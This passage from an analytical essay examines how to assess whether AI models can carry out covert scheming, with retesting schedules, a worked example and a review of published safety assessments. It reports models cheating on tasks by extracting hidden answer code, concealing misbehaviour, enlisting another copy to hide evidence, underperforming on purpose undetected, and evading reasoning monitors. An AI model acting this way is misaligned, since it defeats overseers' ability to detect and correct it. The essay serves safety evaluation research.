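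The equal-step assumption is only roughly right. If every run stopped at its first failure, the older checkpoint should have averaged about 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Its failures may have clustered at some hard later steps, though ten runs are too few to tell. Ten runs are also too few to establish that the completion rate doubled. If both checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower is further evidence of a real improvement, since the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 runs and the older one never did.

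An assessor should record which checkpoint produced each result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces a disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 partly to people using results from different checkpoints. The checkpoints had the same name, but the later one was much stronger.

### When to test again

The completion rate can also be used to estimate how long a verdict will last. Suppose a model has a constant risk of failure per hour of human work. If its time horizon doubles, that risk halves, and the completion rate on a fixed task becomes the square root of what it was. A rate of 30% would become 55%. The number of doublings needed to go from the current rate S to a limit L is:

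d = log₂(ln S / ln L)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and log₂ is the base-2 logarithm. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. METR's figures for software tasks imply a doubling time of about 4 months if they include Mythos Preview. The table uses these three doubling times.

| Completion rate now | Limit | Doublings | Months if doubling takes 8 | 4.7 | 4 |
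|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.21 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.62 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.11 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.24 | 9.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The developer also needs time to run the new tests and prepare safeguards. If this takes a month, a model that completes 1% of tasks, with a limit of 5%, needs retesting after about two months on the middle trend and six weeks on the fastest. An annual review would be far too late. These trends come from hacking and software tasks, so an assessor who has measurements of coherence or planning over time should use those instead.

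The developer should repeat the decisive tests before using any new checkpoint, and whenever it adds tools or memory, increases the time or token limit, or allows many more copies. Scheduled tests alone aren't enough, because a new version can cover several months of the trend at once. The last row of the table shows the change between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, taking their completion rates at face value. A similar jump would take a model from 0.1% to just over 5% without any new model release.

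Balesni and colleagues propose spacing tests by increases in general capability, measured, for example, by the computing power that goes into a model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rely on a related assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect general capability to grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, even if progress per month becomes very fast. If they are right, tests spaced by computing power will catch improvements that an annual review would miss.

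The Zero Energy results are a reason not to rely on this for every skill. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. If Sol's true success rate was 5% per run and GPT-6 Astra's was about 76%, the low end of what 11 successes allow, the gap would still be about 3.5 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the middle rate. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". General capability may well have grown smoothly throughout, since smooth gains at many steps can look like a jump in how often a model completes a long task.

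### The uneven model from start to verdict

We can now apply the procedure to the uneven model from the first section. It scored 98 for recall, 99 for speed, 97 for breadth of knowledge, 40 for planning and 35 for coherence, and a competent professional scores 60. A company wants to use it as a coding agent for several months, with files for notes, planning software and access to project documents. The assessor worries about a covert campaign against the company lasting just as long. M is 20 times A, so the company should release the model only if the chance that it could carry out such a campaign is below 5%.

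The assessor first lists the functions, then tests the doubtful ones on harmless projects that would take a professional a month, giving the model the same tools it has in deployment. All the results are invented.

| Function | Indispensable? | What could perform it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an opposed overseer | Yes | Breadth, documents | Clear pass |
| Playing along with the overseer | No, evading or persuading could replace it | Ordinary helpful behaviour | Clear pass |
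| Getting a workable plan | Yes | Planning, recall, planning software | 28 of 40 projects |
| Staying on course | Yes | Coherence, notes, other copies | 4 of 40 projects, given a sound plan |
| Doing the damage | Yes | Breadth, existing access | Clear pass |

The scheme therefore depends on planning and staying on course. Either function would be a cut set by itself if the model couldn't perform it. If the two results are independent, the model should finish about 7% of whole projects (0.7 × 0.1). In a separate end-to-end test, it finishes 3 of 40, or 7.5%.

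| Assumption | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence is strictly necessary, at a level of 60 | 35 is 2.5 standard deviations too low, so p is at most 0.6% | Release |
| Coherence is strictly necessary, at a level of 50 | 35 is 1.5 standard deviations too low, so p could be 6.7% | Restrict, narrowly |
| Planning and coherence have floors of 30, with full compensation above them | Both exceed the floor, and the plain average is 74 | Restrict |
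| Harmonic mean of all five skills, threshold 60 | 59.4 | Too close to call, so restrict |
| Structure unknown, so the end-to-end test decides | 7.5%, and possibly as high as 18% | Restrict |

Based on the first row, the assessor could clear the model comfortably, but only if nothing can substitute for coherence and a covert campaign needs the level of a professional. The assessor has no evidence for either claim, and the notes make the first one doubtful. In the second row, the model might also lack the planning ability it needs, which would lower p to about 1% if the errors in the two scores were independent. But a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability would understate both scores, so the assessor shouldn't rely on the errors being independent.

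The end-to-end result is the most direct evidence, and it is over the 5% limit. It could overstate the model's ability, because secrecy would make a real campaign harder than a harmless project, or understate it, if the model failed on purpose. The assessor has no measurements that would justify lowering the figure, and so concludes that the company shouldn't release the model in this form.

The company then proposes removing the notes and every other way of storing information between sessions. The model now finishes none of 40 projects, but its success rate could still be as high as 7.2%, so the assessor asks for 19 more runs. It finishes none of those either, which lowers the upper limit to just under 5%. That barely meets the standard and leaves no margin for the model to improve. After 299 runs without a success, the upper limit is just under 1%, and the company can release this version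 for about two months before testing it again. At the $168 to $429 that a typical successful Zero Energy run cost, 299 runs would cost roughly $50,000 to $130,000, though month-long projects could cost much more.

If the company gives the model its notes back, the release verdict no longer applies, even if the model hasn't changed. With notes, a better plan could raise the completion rate from about 7% to at most 10%, whereas perfect coherence would raise it to 70%. Between tests, the assessor should therefore watch most closely for anything that helps the model stay coherent, including better memory in the software around it.

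## How published safety assessments treat uneven results

A reader of any published safety assessment can ask which abilities relevant to scheming the assessors measured, how they combined the results, whether they let strengths offset weaknesses, and what would reverse the verdict. The answers matter most when the verdict depends on the model lacking some ability. If it depends on the model's good behaviour or on safeguards instead, a low planning score hardly affects it.

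### What Anthropic expected in 2024

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of the safety arguments it might need for future models. It thought the cleanest argument that current models wouldn't cause a catastrophe was probably that they weren't capable of it. Its policy at the time relied on early-warning tests, and if a model didn't trigger them, that was in effect this same argument.

The sketches describe a hypothetical model that has triggered such tests, both for a dangerous ability such as cyberattack and for sabotage. Sabotage here includes damaging an organisation's work, hiding abilities or motives until deployment, and undermining oversight. The model's developers "can't make a simple case based on lack of capabilities". They can't rule out that the model can do these things, but they don't know that it can.

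That is enough to undermine ordinary testing, because the model might fail on purpose. The developers then need evidence that their tests and monitoring would withstand a model trying to defeat them, or that the model is aligned enough not to try. Anthropic sketched three arguments of this kind, including one that would involve checking the model's internal activity for signs of deception. It thought none fully succeeded.

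### Verdicts that rest on missing ability

Google DeepMind comes closest to stating a combining rule. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets two levels for instrumental reasoning. A model reaches Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 if DeepMind can't rule this out even when automated systems monitor the model's reasoning.

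"Enough situational awareness and stealth" could mean enough of each, or enough of the two together, in which case great stealth might make up for modest awareness. DeepMind's weakest-link argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the first reading, so a shortfall in either was enough to clear the model.

METR also relied mainly on missing ability when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it couldn't measure that ability well. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

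| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring programming skill. But a model that completes a task by a forbidden route has done so without the intended skill, and that ability matters when assessing scheming. Still, counting every such attempt as a success would be too generous, because a bug in a test environment may have no equivalent in a real company's systems.

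METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It therefore didn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that Sol met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

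METR named no particular skill that Sol lacked, so readers have to infer how it combined Sol's strengths and weaknesses. It seems to have judged overall capability, which lets the two average out. This is a reasonable way to judge progress in research, but it is less useful for assessing scheming, because a model that matches its rivals overall may be well ahead of them in one function that scheming requires.

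On alignment, METR found Sol's cheating and concealment reassuring in one respect, because they were fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported them. This suggests that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR would therefore worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, as they might have learned to hide them. However, catching clumsy concealment is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch skilful concealment. METR adds that the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

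METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This structure makes explicit that an agent needs all three. But "means" covers many skills, like "can scheme" in the product that Balesni and colleagues use, and the heading doesn't specify how those skills combine.

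### Anthropic's claim about covert abilities

Anthropic now assesses its models largely through risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a chapter on these reports and moves the notes on the older safety levels to an appendix.

Some of Anthropic's assessments consider abilities close to those a scheme would require. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action among the relevant capabilities. In an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found the model's limitations strongly reassuring about routes to harm that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less reassuring about other routes. Judging each route separately is a better way to account for a weakness than giving a single verdict for every kind of scheme.

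Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, sabotaging the training of later models, operating outside the company's control, or influencing government decisions. Success on any one pathway would be enough, so a weakness that blocks only one leaves seven open. Anthropic separately argues that the list is sufficient, largely on the grounds that it has thought carefully about what else could happen.

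Anthropic then divides the risk from these pathways between misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the calculation is roughly:

risk = chance of the misalignment × harm it would cause × chance that mitigation fails

This rule is conjunctive. Anthropic considers the first factor high for known misalignment because it has observed examples, so keeping that risk low depends on the other two factors. Anthropic mostly describes the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low" rather than numbers, so a reader can't multiply them.

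The product depends on an inability claim: "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on. The claim supports several of the factors in the product, though it isn't one of them. For example, Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it.

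The factors can therefore go wrong together, like the redundant seals in NASA's example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that covert abilities are strong. Severe hidden misalignment and failed mitigation each have a 50% chance if those abilities are strong and a 5% chance if they are weak. Each factor then averages 9.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.9%. But the chance that both go wrong is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.7%, three times as high. This invented example shows why an assessor should test the claim about covert abilities more thoroughly than the claims that depend on it.

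Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This is the twenty-step argument for the weakest-link reading, which relies on the model being unable to repair its mistakes. The defence also has four steps. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would make several attempts, that many would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, that it would detect at least one, and that it would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the steps before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

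According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. A saturated test can't support an inability argument because it no longer reveals anything the model can't do. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred back to the August report and acknowledged increased uncertainty after recent incidents.

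### Judging a new model by an old one

Anthropic sometimes reaches a verdict on a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic said that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It also cited the covert capabilities it had observed and the absence of new concerning alignment properties.

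The word "overall" conceals a combining rule. If the new model is better at some things and worse at others, the verdict depends on the rule, as these invented scores show:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95 | 80 |
| Breadth of knowledge | 95 | 80 |
| Coherence over long tasks | 40 | 55 |
| Plain average | 77 | 72 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 55 |

A newer model can be less capable than an older one on average but more capable under the weakest-link rule, and something similar could be true of Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that the model beats Fable 5 on some evaluations and that long-horizon knowledge work is among its largest gains over Claude Opus 4.8. He also argues that its speed, lower price and better instructions can offset its weaknesses. That is plausible for ordinary work, but he doesn't test it for scheming. Comparing Opus 5 and Fable 5 on each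 function that scheming requires would be much more informative than comparing them overall.

A verdict based on comparison with an older model also depends on that model's rating. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in a report that covered Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5. "Very low" may therefore no longer be the right starting point for the comparison, though this doesn't make Opus 5 riskier than Fable 5.

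### Verdicts that rest on alignment and safeguards

OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra depends much less on what the model can't do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports that Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold covers only cybersecurity, so weaknesses in other domains don't offset a high score, and it takes into account what the model can do with tools. However, it isn't a threshold for scheming, and OpenAI gives no rule for combining recall, planning and coherence.

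OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at the Critical level, even when only OpenAI's staff use them. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

This result is hard to interpret because OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80% of the cases, producing 80 flags. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times and been caught 80% of the time, or misbehaved 100 times and been caught 40% of the time. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, so there is no particular reason to think that detection fell by half in ordinary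 work. But the number of flags alone can't rule out such a drop.

Part of the inability argument still holds here. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. METR (2026) had similarly judged that earlier models would find it very hard to defeat monitoring with access to their planning. If a scheme needs a lot of written reasoning, an inability to hide that reasoning could be a weakest link. Good recall would weaken this argument, though, because a model that remembers a plan has less to work out in writing.

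On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested, and the limits of monitoring.

### How close the assessments are to the 2024 scenario

OpenAI's case for Astra has nearly reached the point Anthropic described in 2024. OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, and when told to underperform on purpose in OpenAI's tests, Astra could do so without being caught. OpenAI's remaining inability argument covers only schemes that need a lot of reasoning. Anthropic's August report is about halfway to that point. It relies heavily on alignment evidence and mitigation, but much of that evidence is convincing only if models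 have weak covert abilities. METR's judgement on Sol and DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro still rest mainly on the models' lack of ability. These assessments cover different models at different times, so the contrast doesn't show that one organisation is more cautious than another.

| Assessment | Abilities considered | Combining rule | Can strengths offset weaknesses? | Verdict and main basis | What would reverse it |
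|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Situational awareness, stealth | Stated: both needed | No | Safe from severe harm through scheming; missing ability | Both abilities present, or tools that supply the missing one |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Software and research tasks | Inferred: overall capability | Yes, implicitly | Not capable of fully automating AI research; missing ability | Greater capability, or signs that models hide misbehaviour |
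| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Covert capabilities | Stated at the top level: a product of factors | Not stated | "Low" risk; a mixture of all three bases | Evidence of strong covert capabilities |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 | Overall and covert capabilities | Inferred: comparison with Fable 5 | Yes, implicitly | No greater concern than Fable 5; comparison and alignment evidence | A relevant advantage over Fable 5, or a worse rating for Fable 5 |
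| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, control over its own reasoning | Stated for cybersecurity, none for scheming | Not stated | Released with safeguards; alignment evidence and monitoring | Serious misbehaviour that monitors miss |

To check these verdicts, a reader would need the following:

- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores for awareness and stealth with the prompts, memory and tools of the deployed system.
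- For GPT-5.6 Sol, results for each task with the cheating attempts shown separately, and the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.
- For Anthropic's August report, the test results behind the claim about covert abilities, and an estimate of the total risk if that claim is wrong. METR's *Featured Research* lists outside reviews of several earlier Anthropic reports, but its review of the February 2026 report covers only automated research.
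- For Claude Opus 5, a comparison with Fable 5 at each function that a scheme requires.
- For GPT-6 Astra, the share of serious misbehaviour that monitors catch in ordinary work, with separate figures for tasks that need little reasoning and tasks that need a lot.
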